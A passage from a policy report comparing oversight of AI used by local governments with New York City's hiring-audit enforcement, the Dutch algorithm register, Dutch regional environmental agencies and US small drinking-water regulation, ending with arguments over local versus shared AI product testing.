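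DCWP had good reason to say it lacked resources for this law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and that the city had given them no new resources when it passed the law. She described an "education-first approach", which suits an agency that doubts its ability to judge a bias audit.

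But the agency was large enough to do better. In 2025 it carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given at a March budget hearing. That year it also won $38.9 million from Starbucks for violating a law on work schedules, the largest worker protection settlement in the city's history. Reviewing 32 bias audits at a full day each would take one employee about six and a half weeks. Following the workbook, phoning the technology office and correcting the hotline's instructions would have taken little more time. The failures came mostly from inattention, made worse by a lack of expertise that another city office could have supplied.

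More staff would help DCWP deal with employers that have posted nothing only if it knew which ones to inspect. That is much easier under the sick leave law, which applies to employers across the city and whose records show whether workers take leave. DCWP and researchers at Harvard found that half of the employees with access to paid sick leave use at least one day a year, so an employer whose records show very low use is probably breaking the law, according to the NYC Central Labor Council. In February 2026 the agency wrote to more than 56,000 employers about the leave law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. DCWP has no comparable records for hiring software. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that breaches often come to light only through structured reviews.

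Accounts differ on whether the agency may investigate without a complaint. The Cornell team wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no such power. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, and they were probably right, since DCWP cited resources as the obstacle in its reply. If so, the agency could work around part of the law's weakness without waiting for the Council. It could write to large employers, as it did about sick leave, and ask whether they score or rank applicants with software and how much weight the scores carry. Some would answer falsely, but investigators could then check their written statements against their records.

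The shortage of money is easing. At a May 2026 hearing, Levine said the agency would gain 181 positions by the 2029 fiscal year, though it planned to use the first of them to carry out major new laws. Even a full-time team for hiring software would mostly find flawed postings if it waited for complaints and read only published audits.

The Council could fix the larger problem with a short amendment. Employers would file their audits with DCWP, and those that screen applicants with software but consider themselves exempt would file a signed explanation. If each explanation took two days to check, one investigator could check a random sample of 100 in a year, giving the city its first estimate of how many claimed exemptions are valid. Employers could still use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.70, because the law requires them to measure bias but leaves the remedy to other laws. Illinois, by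 contrast, now prohibits AI hiring decisions that have a discriminatory effect.

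## Dutch municipalities: a voluntary algorithm register and compulsory regional inspectorates

New York City makes employers publish their bias audits but keeps no list of them. The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register where government bodies, including the country's 342 municipalities, can describe the algorithms they use, but no law requires them to. In environmental enforcement, by contrast, the law requires municipalities to hand much of the work on polluting companies to regional agencies.

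### What an entry contains

The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. Amsterdam already had its own register, and Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) credits the city with inspiring the national one.

An entry in the Algorithm Register describes what an algorithm does and whether it is still in use. It also assigns the algorithm to one of three categories (high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms and others) and has a field for impact assessments. The rural municipality of Berkelland lists a web application that passes on signals that a resident has fallen behind on payments, so that staff can offer help. Under Dutch law, every municipality is expected to follow up such signals, so most probably use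 something similar.

Some register entries are more detailed. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studies the register of one municipality, to which it gives a pseudonym. The register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One of the 18 is Avola, which caseworkers use to determine whether a resident qualifies for welfare. Its entry lists the datasets and articles of law behind the program, states that caseworkers keep discretion over the final decision, and explains how residents can complain or request documents.

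Entries in the Dutch register are written by the government that uses the system, whereas vendors write the forms in the GovAI Coalition's registry. This makes the Dutch entries less like advertising, though an organisation can still leave out whatever it doesn't know or hasn't done. One entry, for software that removes names from documents, leaves the impact assessment field blank.

### Who files

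The register opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 entries and 513 participating organisations by June 5, 2026. Of the 342 municipalities, 195 had published something, almost 90 had joined without publishing, and about 60 had not joined.

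| Type of public body | Number listed | Had published an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Municipalities | 342 | 195 (57%) |
| Regional environment agencies | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Safety regions (fire and disaster response) | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Regional public health services | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The bottom three rows are joint bodies, which carry out tasks for many municipalities. They may use fewer algorithms than a town hall. But a municipality that moves a task to a joint body can also lose track of the software used for it, and a resident who checks only her own municipality's entries would not find that software.

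Filing has spread well beyond the big cities. In February 2024 Amsterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and Rotterdam had filed 118 of the 291 entries, about 40 percent. By June 2026 they had filed 185 of the 1,450, or 13 percent. The typical municipality that has filed lists three algorithms, while Amsterdam lists 69.

Size explains only part of the difference. Asten, with about 17,000 residents, lists 13 algorithms, while Zwolle, Dordrecht and Maastricht, each with more than 100,000, list none. A motivated employee probably matters as much as a large IT department. Sharing staff also seems to help. Hillegom, Lisse and Teylingen run a joint civil service, and each lists three algorithms. Blaricum, Eemnes and Laren share another, and each lists two. In both groups, one team probably wrote the entries for all three municipalities.

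Even the municipalities that file probably omit many of their algorithms. If all 342 listed as many as Asten does, the register would have about 4,400 municipal entries instead of roughly 900. Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for government transparency, estimated that organisations had published only 2 percent of the government's impactful algorithms after two years. The number of entries has slightly more than doubled since, which would bring the share to 4 or 5 percent if the estimate was right. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that central government had registered only 5 percent of its AI systems. Central government is hardly short of staff, so small size cannot be the only reason for the low numbers.

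When Amsterdam's register had three entries, *Dutch Comfort* (2021) argued that it showed only the city's systems and might obscure those of other authorities, such as the police. The national register addresses this objection in principle because it is open to all of government, but ministries had supplied only 4 percent of its entries by December 2024, according to Open State Foundation.

### Why filing stays voluntary

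Parliament asked the government in January 2025 to consider making registration a legal duty. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the interior ministry, replied that September that it was too early. It preferred to turn the Algorithm Framework, its guidance on responsible use, into a standard, with an independent IT auditor checking compliance. A municipality's executive would then account for the audit to the elected council, and the national data protection authority, which has coordinated supervision of algorithms since 2023, would build on that. The ministry also asked the government's audit service to test whether entries in the register are accurate and complete.

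Small municipalities get help with the paperwork. VNG, the national association of municipalities, advises its members on the register. The Algorithm Framework gathers the rules and includes a decision aid for the EU's AI Act, but Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader moet gemeenten helpen bij AI worsteling* notes that learning to use the framework takes work in itself. A clerk in a small municipality would probably benefit more from finished descriptions of the 20 or 30 products that most municipalities use, which she could check and publish.

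The register has been useful to people outside government. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, used it and municipalities' own documents to examine how the ten largest municipalities apply EU privacy law to their algorithms. Most small municipalities have published too little for a similar study.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act will make part of this work compulsory. It sets duties for anyone who uses a high-risk system, and the uses it lists as high-risk include several municipal tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits and screening job applicants.

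A municipality that uses AI to assess welfare claims will have to do the following:

- Follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- Tell claimants that it is using the system on them.
- Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how long and how often the municipality will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the municipality will do if something goes wrong.
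- Register its use of the system in a public EU database, with a summary of that assessment.

The last duty closes a gap in the Dutch register, where the impact assessment field can be left empty. The second duty may be the hardest for a small municipality to meet. If two caseworkers handle all the welfare claims, one of them would have to learn enough about the software to overrule it, and her manager would have to accept the resulting delay.

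The Act also leaves some room for pooling assessments, since it lets a user rely on an earlier one, or on one by the provider, when the cases are similar. VNG or a group of neighbours could perhaps write one assessment for a common welfare system, and each member would add its own oversight arrangements and complaints procedure.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments the EU adopted in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities use by then have until August 2, 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. A municipality could therefore use an existing benefits system without complying for two years and eight months after a new one would have to comply.

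The compulsory part will also be narrow. In June 2026, organisations had labelled only 41 entries in the Dutch register as high-risk AI, about 3 percent of the total. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and this may exclude Avola, which turns the articles of welfare law into code. A resident could still lose her benefits because someone translated the law wrongly. For such systems, the voluntary register will remain the main public source of information.

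### Why the Netherlands pooled environmental enforcement

The Dutch state had already dealt with municipalities that lacked the expertise for a technical task. Municipalities and provinces issue environmental permits and have to check that companies comply with them. An estimated 18,000 companies need such a permit, according to *Milieurisico's door onvoldoende grip op actualisatie vergunningen* (2026), a summary of research by the national environment and transport inspectorate (ILT). That is about 53 per municipality. A town with a chemical warehouse, a metal plating works and fifty farms would need several kinds of specialist, each for only a few days a year.

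In 2008 a government committee under Jan Mans concluded that enforcement was too fragmented and too optional. Mans had been mayor of Enschede in 2000, when a fireworks depot in a residential district exploded and killed 23 people. His committee proposed a national network of about 25 regional agencies, large enough to employ specialists. The government adopted the proposal, and most of the agencies, called *omgevingsdiensten*, started work around 2015.

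Municipalities and provinces jointly own the agencies and must give them a basic set of tasks. The agencies prepare permits, inspect companies and act against violations. The municipality or province remains legally responsible for the permits and decides how much to pay the agency. There are now 26 agencies, but in June 2026 the Algorithm Register still listed 28. It included separate agencies for Arnhem and Nijmegen, which had merged on January 1, according to Provincie Gelderland's *Jaarverslag Uitvoering en Handhaving 2025*.

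The agencies' combined budget was about €573 million in 2021 and €642 million in 2023, according to a letter to the government from VNG (2026). If each employee costs about €100,000 a year, the 2023 budget would pay for about 6,400 people, or well over 200 per agency, far more than any AI oversight body for local government has.

### What the agencies improved

Oostdijk, van Gilse and colleagues (2025) conclude that the regional agencies are a large improvement on the system before 2015. Their report, *Staat van VTH*, is the first edition of a study that the law requires every two years. They relied mostly on documents, questionnaires and interviews with the organisations involved, and did not measure pollution or public health. Still, few of their interviewees seem to have wanted the old system back.

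A second expert review can catch faults in permits before they are issued. Between 2021 and 2025, the national inspectorate, ILT, could advise on 1,992 permit procedures and chose 610 of them based on risk. It found shortcomings, such as excessive emissions or weak safety measures, in 19 percent of these, about 116 cases. After its advice and the rest of the procedure, fewer than 1 percent still had shortcomings. Because ILT picked the riskier cases, 19 percent overstates the problem in ordinary permits. But by reading about 120 files a year, a small national team found faults that regional specialists had missed or not yet corrected. A national team could check the riskiest public AI systems in much the same way.

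The agencies have also begun to review each other and have completed a first round. Staff from one agency examine another's work and give feedback as critical peers. Oostdijk and colleagues think this could help a good deal if the reviewers are critical enough.

### What they did not

In 2021 a second committee, under the former minister Jozias van Aartsen, found that the system was still not in order. Enforcement varied between regions, and agencies often lacked the knowledge to match the companies they dealt with. According to a letter to parliament from the state secretary, copied on 1848.nl as *Traject robuustheid omgevingsdiensten* (2026), the committee linked both problems to avoidable damage to health and the environment. The letter says the system must become less fragmented and less optional, which is almost exactly what Mans said in 2008.

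The lack of basic records remains one of the worst problems. ILT reported in November 2026 that 21 of the 26 agencies do not know whether their companies' permits are up to date, or know this for only some companies. An outdated permit may allow a technique that now pollutes more than necessary, and inspectors can enforce only what the permit says. The agencies blamed poor computer systems, the pressure of new applications and uncooperative companies. ILT concluded that extra staff alone would not solve the problem and that agencies could benefit from sharing good methods, which they seldom do. The better agencies first built a reliable list of sites and permits, then worked through it over several years. Most municipalities also have no reliable list of their AI systems, and an AI product can go out of date much faster than a factory permit.

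Pooling also did not protect routine inspections. ILT found from the agencies' annual reports for 2022 that when money and staff were short, agencies put permit applications and requests for advice ahead of planned inspections. In the reports for 2023, agencies were falling behind on the applications too. Agencies hear complaints about late permits but not about missed inspections. A shared AI team that both answered requests and checked systems already in use would face the same pressure.

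The Environment Act of January 2024 added to the paperwork by replacing many permits with general rules and notifications. An advisory council found that inspectors now spend more time at their desks and that more companies escape notice, according to Dagblad010's *Onderzoek* (2026). One person involved told the council that they were supervising "the crumbs instead of the cookies". Figures for Gelderland fit this, although they come from the province's own department and not a regional agency. The department handled 1,613 applications and notifications in 2021 and 3,212 in 2025, while its inspections fell from 2,036 to 1,449.

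### A minimum size

After the Van Aartsen report, the national government, provinces and municipalities agreed on minimum criteria for the agencies. An agency needs an annual turnover of at least €16.5 million, a director with enough authority, and money for innovation and data analysis. All agencies were to comply by April 1, 2026.

The deadline had some effect. In September 2025 only four agencies met the criteria, and the ministry expected another fifteen to do so in time, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. Gemeente.nu's *Negen omgevingsdiensten voldoen nog niet aan eisen* (2026) reports that 17 of the 26 complied. The other nine have until July 1, 2027 to comply or explain how they will. Some are nearly there. IJmond is exploring a merger, and the Achterhoek agency wants to merge with its neighbour Veluwe in 2030. In Friesland it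 is unclear whether every municipality has handed over all the tasks that the law requires, more than ten years after most agencies began. Compulsory membership therefore doesn't guarantee that a municipality transfers all the required work.

A turnover floor is easy to check but is a weak measure of quality. In *Motie van de leden Zalinyan en Kostić*, a parliamentary motion, Zalinyan and Kostić (2026) objected that the floor gives agencies a perverse incentive to take over work that municipalities do themselves. They have a point, since an agency with €15 million in turnover could meet the floor by absorbing building inspections without getting any better at judging a chemical plant. The floor still has a purpose, because an agency that can afford only one expert on air emissions has none when that person leaves. The ministry now plans to raise the floor with inflation and add criteria for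 the quality of the work.

### Money and local control

Most of the money still comes from the municipalities and provinces. VNG says the national government's contribution to strengthening the system is €19.4 million in 2026 and will fall to €17.4 million in 2029. That is about 3 percent of what the agencies spent in 2023. VNG wants another €30 million to €60 million a year. It has an interest in the outcome because it represents bodies that would otherwise pay, but it is hard to see how poorer regions could meet national standards without more national money or cuts elsewhere.

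A bill now before the government would write the criteria into law and let the minister step in when a region neglects its duties. VNG supports the criteria but objects strongly to the bill. Municipal councils comment on their agency's draft budget each year. VNG argues that if a national decree fixes the minimum budget and the amount for innovation, councils will keep that right but have nothing left to decide. It also considers the bill unconstitutional, because the state may require municipalities to carry out a task but may not dictate how they organise and finance the body that does it. In VNG's view, provinces and councils already have the tools to correct a weak agency and should use them better.

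Oostdijk and colleagues found that scrutiny by councils had never really got going and that supervision from above drew heavy criticism. Provinces, which supervise the municipalities, disagree about their role. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026), the ministry responsible for the agencies, some act as a critical friend and others as a legal enforcer. VNG itself concedes that some regions deliberately refuse to catch up and that this hurts municipalities that want to improve. Pollution also crosses municipal borders, so a council that underfunds inspection saves money partly at its neighbours' expense.

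That does not settle the constitutional question, and a council has fair reasons to resist paying for standards it did not set. But most municipalities seldom exercise the control they would lose. This is also a bad sign for the interior ministry's plans for algorithms, which depend on the same councils to question their executives about an audit of AI systems.

The state secretary is responsible for the environmental system and regularly has to answer for matters in which the office has no authority to intervene, according to *Kamerbrief Voortgang versterking VTH-stelsel juni 2026* (2026), a briefing note from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. The ministry planned to send a revised bill to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, in the second half of 2026. Until a law passes, the state secretary can offer the nine agencies money to merge and talk to their provinces,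 but cannot make the agencies meet the standard.

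## Small American water systems under a federal safety law

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on contaminants in drinking water and act against any system that breaks them, whereas the Dutch state cannot yet force a weak environment agency to meet its standards. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) counts 49,738 community water systems, which serve the same residents all year. Of these, 54 percent serve 500 people or fewer, and 91 percent serve 10,000 or fewer. Local governments own about half, and most of the rest are private.

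Federal drinking water law holds tens of thousands of small operators to one national standard, and nobody has tried anything like this with AI. Researchers have decades of records on how often these operators violate the standard, including the years since 1996, when Congress began adding help for the weakest systems.

### How the law works

EPA sets limits for more than 90 contaminants, as close to the health goal as technology and cost allow. If measuring a contaminant isn't practical, EPA requires a treatment instead, such as a process that removes or inactivates 99.99 percent of viruses.

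Each system's operator takes water samples on a fixed schedule, has them tested and sends the results to the state. The number of samples ranges from about 50 a year to more than 1,000, depending on the system's size and water source. The operator must also send customers an annual report on their water and warn them of violations, within 24 hours if the danger is urgent.

State staff decide whether each system has broken a rule, and they inspect its wells, pumps, treatment and management. Most enforcement starts with a letter or phone call. If that fails, the state can issue a formal order with deadlines, fine the system or go to court. Every three months the state sends EPA a list of violations and enforcement actions, but not the underlying test results.

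EPA uses a points system to decide which cases come first. An urgent health violation scores 10 points, other health violations and some serious testing failures score 5, and lesser failures score 1. A system gets another point for each year its oldest violation stays open. At 11 points it becomes an enforcement priority, and the state has six months to bring it back into compliance or take formal action. For example, a system with one ordinary health violation and five late reports, all a year old, would score 11.

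If a state does too little, EPA can inspect and enforce there itself. States volunteer for their role, which avoids the problem in *Printz*. Wyoming has declined, so EPA runs the programme there. Federal grants cover up to 75 percent of the cost for states that accept. Water systems have no such choice, but the Act regulates them as suppliers of water, whether a town or a company owns them.

### Size and violations

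*National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) tracked 17,900 community systems from 1982 to 2015. It counted only health-based violations, in which the water exceeded a limit or the operator failed to treat it as required. Each year, between 9 million and 45 million people relied on a system with at least one such violation. In 2015, 9 percent of systems had one. Only 11 percent of the systems had violations in consecutive years.

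Violations were more common in rural areas, and they rose sharply after the EPA introduced new rules. The rules on disinfection by-products that took effect in the early 2000s opened a clear gap in violations between rural and suburban areas. Chlorine forms more of these by-products the longer water sits in the pipes, and it sits longer where houses are far apart. Rural systems also have less money and fewer technical staff to deal with the problem.

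The total number of violations more than doubled over the period, but the number of regulated contaminants rose from 22 to 91, so a system can supply the same water as before and be newly in violation. Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Water Works*, avoided this problem by collecting 266 million test readings from 48 states. They found that the share of readings above current health standards fell by half between 2003 and 2019.

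Allaire and her colleagues left out systems serving 500 people or fewer because those systems are more likely to report poorly, so their findings don't directly cover more than half of today's community systems. EPA's evaluation includes these small systems. In the 2021 fiscal year, 6.5 percent of systems serving 10,000 people or fewer had a health-based violation, compared with about 4 percent of larger ones. The table shows the odds of a violation for each system size relative to the smallest, after EPA adjusted for water source and type of owner.

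| People served | Odds of a health-based violation | Odds of a testing, reporting or notification violation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 501–3,300 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 3,301–10,000 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

A system's size is still a weak predictor of its violations. Size, water source and ownership together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in health-based violations. About 84 percent of all community systems reported no such violations in five years, and most of those systems are small. A regulator who targeted every small system would spend most of the effort on systems with no reported health-based violations.

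EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* has the newest national totals, which cover 2023 and include places such as schools and campsites that have their own water supply. In that year, 5,018 systems were an enforcement priority at some point, and 93 percent of them served 3,300 people or fewer. Roughly 94 percent of all public water systems are that small, so small systems were about as likely as larger ones to be an enforcement priority.

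### When nobody tests

Most violations involve no known contamination. In 2023, 4 percent of public water systems had a health-based violation, while 20 percent failed to test or report as required. Many of these failures, such as sending a form a week late, are harmless. But if an operator skips an arsenic test, nobody knows how much arsenic is in the water, and the system has no violation for excess arsenic on its record.

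Missed tests can make a weak group of water systems look safer than a strong one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 small systems have too much arsenic, but 60 of those 100 never test for it. The state records 40 violations of the arsenic limit, a rate of 4 percent. If 50 of 1,000 large systems have too much arsenic and all of them test, the state records 50 violations, or 5 percent. The small systems are twice as likely to have too much arsenic, yet their recorded violation rate is lower.

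*Drinking Water* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that systems that had failed to test or report were significantly more likely to have health-based violations as well. Using EPA's 2009 audits of 14 states, GAO also estimated that those states had left out or misreported 26 percent of health-based violations and 84 percent of testing and reporting violations in the national database. The first estimate is rough, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, and both are old. EPA stopped the audits in 2010 for lack of money.

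State offices caused much of the gap. In 91 percent of the errors involving health-based violations, the state had judged compliance wrongly, usually by not citing a system that had broken a rule. The rest were mistakes in passing data to EPA. State agencies are supposed to make up for small systems' lack of capacity, but they lacked capacity too. Of 41 federal and state officials who answered a survey question about the misjudgements, 35 blamed inadequate training and 34 blamed inadequate staffing.

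A state that searches thoroughly for problems can also seem worse than its neighbours. Six states reported 68 percent of the violations of EPA's groundwater rule, and EPA thinks differences in how states apply the rule may be an important reason. In 2019, 83 percent of the systems that broke the rule had failed to fix a serious fault that an inspector had found. A state whose inspectors found fewer faults would record fewer of these violations.

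EPA (2022) states that 96 percent of systems serving fewer than 1,000 people had no violations in 2020. That almost certainly refers to health-based violations, since more than a quarter of all systems, most of them small, broke some rule in 2023. A reader could easily misread the figure as meaning that 96 percent of small systems had tested their water and found it safe.

Rule changes also affect the trend in recorded violations. EPA recorded health-based violations at 15,073 public systems in 2014 and 6,045 in 2023. Part of the drop came from a 2016 revision of the coliform bacteria rule, which stopped counting some test results as health-based violations. EPA has decided to collect the test results themselves from states every year. This should make it easier to tell whether a drop in violations reflects cleaner water or changed definitions, though skipped tests will still leave gaps in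 the data.

Many known violations stay open for a long time. At the end of the 2021 measurement period, 73 percent of community systems with health-based violations had not returned to compliance, and 30 percent had been out of compliance for more than a year. Epstein, Nost and colleagues found in *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* that the share of all violations recorded as resolved fell from 43 percent in 2005 to 22 percent in 2024. Recent violations have had less time to be fixed, which probably explains some of the fall but not a decline that lasted nearly two decades. Informal enforcement, such as letters and visits, became more common over the same period.

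### Building operators' capacity

In 1996 Congress responded to small systems' troubles by requiring states to help them. Each state must ensure that new systems have the technical, managerial and financial capacity to comply, and must have a strategy for improving existing ones. EPA can withhold part of a state's federal loan money if it does neither. The same amendments pushed states to certify operators, so that the people running treatment plants have passed an exam.

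There appears to be no national estimate of how many violations these programmes have prevented. One would be hard to produce because every state had to take part, leaving researchers no untouched states for comparison. The number of community systems with health-based violations fell by about 15 percent between 2017 and 2021, but EPA lists several possible causes, including stricter enforcement and operators getting used to newer rules.

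The records show that the original problem persists. EPA's 2022 study identified 334 systems, each serving fewer than 1,000 people, that had health-based violations in at least three of the four quarters of every year from 2016 to 2018. State officials said that 80 percent of these systems faced at least one technical, managerial or financial barrier. The officials were not asked about similar systems that complied, so the figure does not prove that the barriers caused the violations. But the barriers remained after two decades of capacity programmes.

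Since 2018, states have also had to consider how to encourage asset management plans, in which a system lists its pipes and pumps, estimates when each will fail and budgets for replacements. Only four states or other enforcing authorities require some of their systems to have such a plan. The EPA reported in 2024 that these policies were too new to have a measurable effect.

### Loans

The 1996 amendments also created the Drinking Water State Revolving Fund. The federal government gives money to a loan fund in each state, the state lends it to water systems at low interest, and their repayments pay for new loans. States must reserve at least 15 percent for systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, provided enough of them have suitable projects. In practice, small and rural communities received about a third of the money lent or granted in 2024 ($1.88 billion of $5.6 billion), according to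 EPA's *2024 DWSRF Annual Report* (2025).

The loan programme has the strongest evidence of any of these forms of support. Using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme, Keiser and colleagues found that the loans reduced pollution and lowered death rates among older Americans. They estimate that such loans could eliminate pollution above health standards for $46 a year per person. The cost is probably higher in small towns, where fewer customers share each treatment plant. Their pollution data also have the usual gap, because systems that skip tests supply no readings.

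In *Financial Assistance and Environmental Compliance*, Anica and Elbakidze studied the sister fund for wastewater, looking at treatment plants in nine states between 2010 and 2018. Plants that received loans had worse compliance records than those that did not, and their violations fell within two years of getting the money. Some might have improved anyway after an unusually bad period, but the result is consistent with what Keiser and colleagues found for drinking water.

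The loans reach few systems, however. *Drinking Water Equity*, a study by the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, found that 7.1 percent of eligible systems received help from 2011 to 2020. Places with more health-based violations were more likely to get money, but small communities were less likely to. As with the cybersecurity grants, someone has to plan a project and apply.

A low-interest loan can still be expensive for a small town. If a town of 200 households borrows $2 million for an arsenic filter and repays it over 20 years at 1.36 percent, the average interest rate in 2024, it pays about $115,000 a year, or $574 per household. Split among 20,000 households, the same loan would cost each less than $6 a year. States can forgive part of the debt, and in 2024 they gave $1.53 billion in forgiveness and similar subsidies. If the state forgave half the loan, each household in the small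 town would still pay $287 a year.

The law also bars water systems from spending loans on monitoring, operation or maintenance, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 300j12*. A town can therefore borrow for a new filter but not to pay the person who takes the samples, although missed tests and reports are the most common violation. The restriction makes financial sense, because borrowing for running costs would leave a town with debt and no lasting asset. But it means that loans, the best-proven form of support, do little to improve the records on which the whole system relies.

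### Travelling advisers

Technical advisers, often called circuit riders, visit small systems to help with jobs such as finding a leak, adjusting the chlorine or filling in the state's forms. The 1996 amendments let states spend up to 2 percent of their federal loan money on technical help for systems serving 10,000 people or fewer, and EPA also pays for advisers.

EPA's Compliance Advisors programme suits an office with one part-time operator, who may need in-person help more than another manual. EPA publishes figures on how many places the advisers help but not on what happens to them afterwards. The programme helped 119 small drinking water systems in 2023. Even if all 119 had been enforcement priorities, they would make up only about 2.5 percent of the small systems on the priority list. EPA says its broader water assistance has reached more than 5,000 communities since the 2023 fiscal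 year, but that includes help with sewage, stormwater and funding applications.

EPA could measure the effect of these visits cheaply because it has too few advisers to visit every eligible system at once. Apart from some emergencies, which would have to come first, it could randomly choose which systems get a visit first, then compare their missed tests and open violations a year later with those of systems still waiting. Without such a comparison, EPA couldn't tell whether a system that improved after a visit would have improved anyway.

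### Mergers

The most drastic remedy for a failing system is to have another system take over some or all of its work. A town can connect its pipes to a larger neighbour's system and close its own plant, or keep its pipes and buy treated water. Between 2017 and 2021, the number of community systems fell by about 1 percent while the number of people they served rose by 3 percent, which suggests some systems were merging.

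A 2015 California law, Senate Bill 88, lets the State Water Resources Control Board order a larger water system to take over a neighbouring system that serves a poor community and consistently fails to provide safe water. The board must first encourage a voluntary merger, allow at least six months for negotiation and hold a public meeting. The law also limits the larger system's legal liability and stops it from raising existing customers' charges merely because of the merger. In 2016 the board used the power to make the city of Tulare supply Matheny Tract, a small community whose wells contained too much arsenic.

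These safeguards address the main reason neighbours resist, which is fear of inheriting old pipes and lawsuits. Many systems need help. A 2022 state assessment of 3,066 California systems found that 11 percent were consistently failing and another 17 percent were at risk. The state predicted trouble partly from a system's finances and management, so it could offer help before the water became unsafe.

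No national study appears to have compared merged systems with similar ones that stayed independent. Allaire and colleagues recommend mergers where feasible but did not test them. Their closest evidence is that systems that bought treated water were 0.9 percentage points less likely to violate the coliform rule in a given year than those that used groundwater. That is a useful difference, since only 4.6 percent of their yearly records had such a violation.

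Purchased water travels further, which gives disinfection by-products more time to form. In an EPA analysis, 4.9 percent of systems that bought at least some of their water broke the rule on these by-products, compared with 1.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap may come from differences in source, because river and lake water produces more by-products than groundwater.

Official counts can exaggerate the benefit of a merger. When a failing system closes, it disappears from the list of violators at once, whether or not its former customers' water has improved. To find out, a researcher would have to keep testing tap water in the old service area.

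### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Two laboratories measuring the arsenic in the same glass of water should get nearly the same answer. A few AI failures are almost as easy to test. For example, a town can check whether a permit chatbot gives the correct fence height. But there is no agreed measure of whether a classroom chatbot makes a child too dependent on it, and the result of a bias test on hiring software depends on which groups and metric the tester chooses.

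EPA's treatment rules offer a partial way around this, since they require a treatment process where measuring a contaminant isn't practical. A regulator could similarly require a caseworker to review every benefit claim that an AI system recommends refusing. However, EPA requires its treatments because scientists have shown that they remove particular microbes. The evidence that a hurried caseworker will catch a system's mistakes is much weaker, so an official could confirm that the review took place without learning whether it protected anyone.

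AI products also change much faster than water standards do. According to Epstein and colleagues, EPA's 2024 limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, were its first for new contaminants in about 20 years. The agency has since proposed withdrawing most of those limits. A fixed yearly test may be enough for a well but would soon be out of date for a chatbot.

Water operators can also do more than town clerks to fix the problems they find. An operator who finds too much arsenic can install a filter, change wells or buy water elsewhere, while a clerk who finds a fault in a leased AI product can usually only complain, switch off a feature or leave the contract. Giving the clerk testing and reporting duties like those EPA places on water systems would therefore put the legal burden on someone with little control over the cause.

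Every well is different, so each water system has to test its own, but towns that use the same AI product could share one test of it.

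## Proposals for dividing the work between local bodies, states, national government and vendors

Proposals differ on who should run a shared test of an AI product, pay for it and act on the result. One leaves the decisions with towns and districts. Others would have local bodies pool the work, have a higher level of government pay for it or do it, or put the duty on a regulator or the vendor. Another would keep the duty local but lighten it for small places. In the United States, the choice also depends on how much power Congress leaves to states and localities, which has been in dispute since 2025.

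### Keeping decisions local

The standard economic argument for local control is the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates set out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It applies to services that benefit only the people of one place and cost the same whether the town or the national government provides them. Oates showed that letting each place choose its own level of such a service is at least as good as giving every place the same level, because people in different places want different things. For example, a retirement town may want a person to answer every question about benefits, while a college town may be happy with a chatbot available late at night.

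AI oversight meets these conditions only in part. Rules on how a town uses AI meet them fairly well, since a town's choice about its own chatbot mostly affects its own residents. Product testing does not, because the hundredth town to test the same chatbot spends as much as the first and learns little new.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 towns use the same chatbot, testing it properly costs $5,000, and writing rules for its use costs $500. A uniform national rule would suit no town exactly, and the poor fit would cost each town $2,000.

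| Who does what | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Each town tests the chatbot and writes its own rules | $550,000 |
| One agency tests the chatbot and writes one rule for all | $205,500 |
| One agency tests the chatbot and each town writes its own rules | $55,000 |

The towns do best when they share the test but each sets its own rules. A town would gain from running its own test only if its use of the product was unusual enough for the shared test to miss something important.

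Supporters of local control also value experimentation. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country, and the same can be true of a city. San José's trouble with vendors led to the GovAI Coalition, and Amsterdam's algorithm register inspired the Dutch national one. The National League of Cities and the National Association of Counties both opposed a 2025 plan in Congress to suspend state and local AI laws, arguing that local governments need the power to protect their residents.

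ICMA's survey of managers suggested that many places make no decision at all. Other towns also learn nothing from an experiment unless somebody records the result, and Ohio did not even track which districts had adopted a policy. Supporters of local control can reply that a shortage of staff is a reason to send help, not to take the decision away. That is a good answer for rules on use but a weaker one for testing, where helping each town separately would mean paying for the same work many times.

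### Pooling the work

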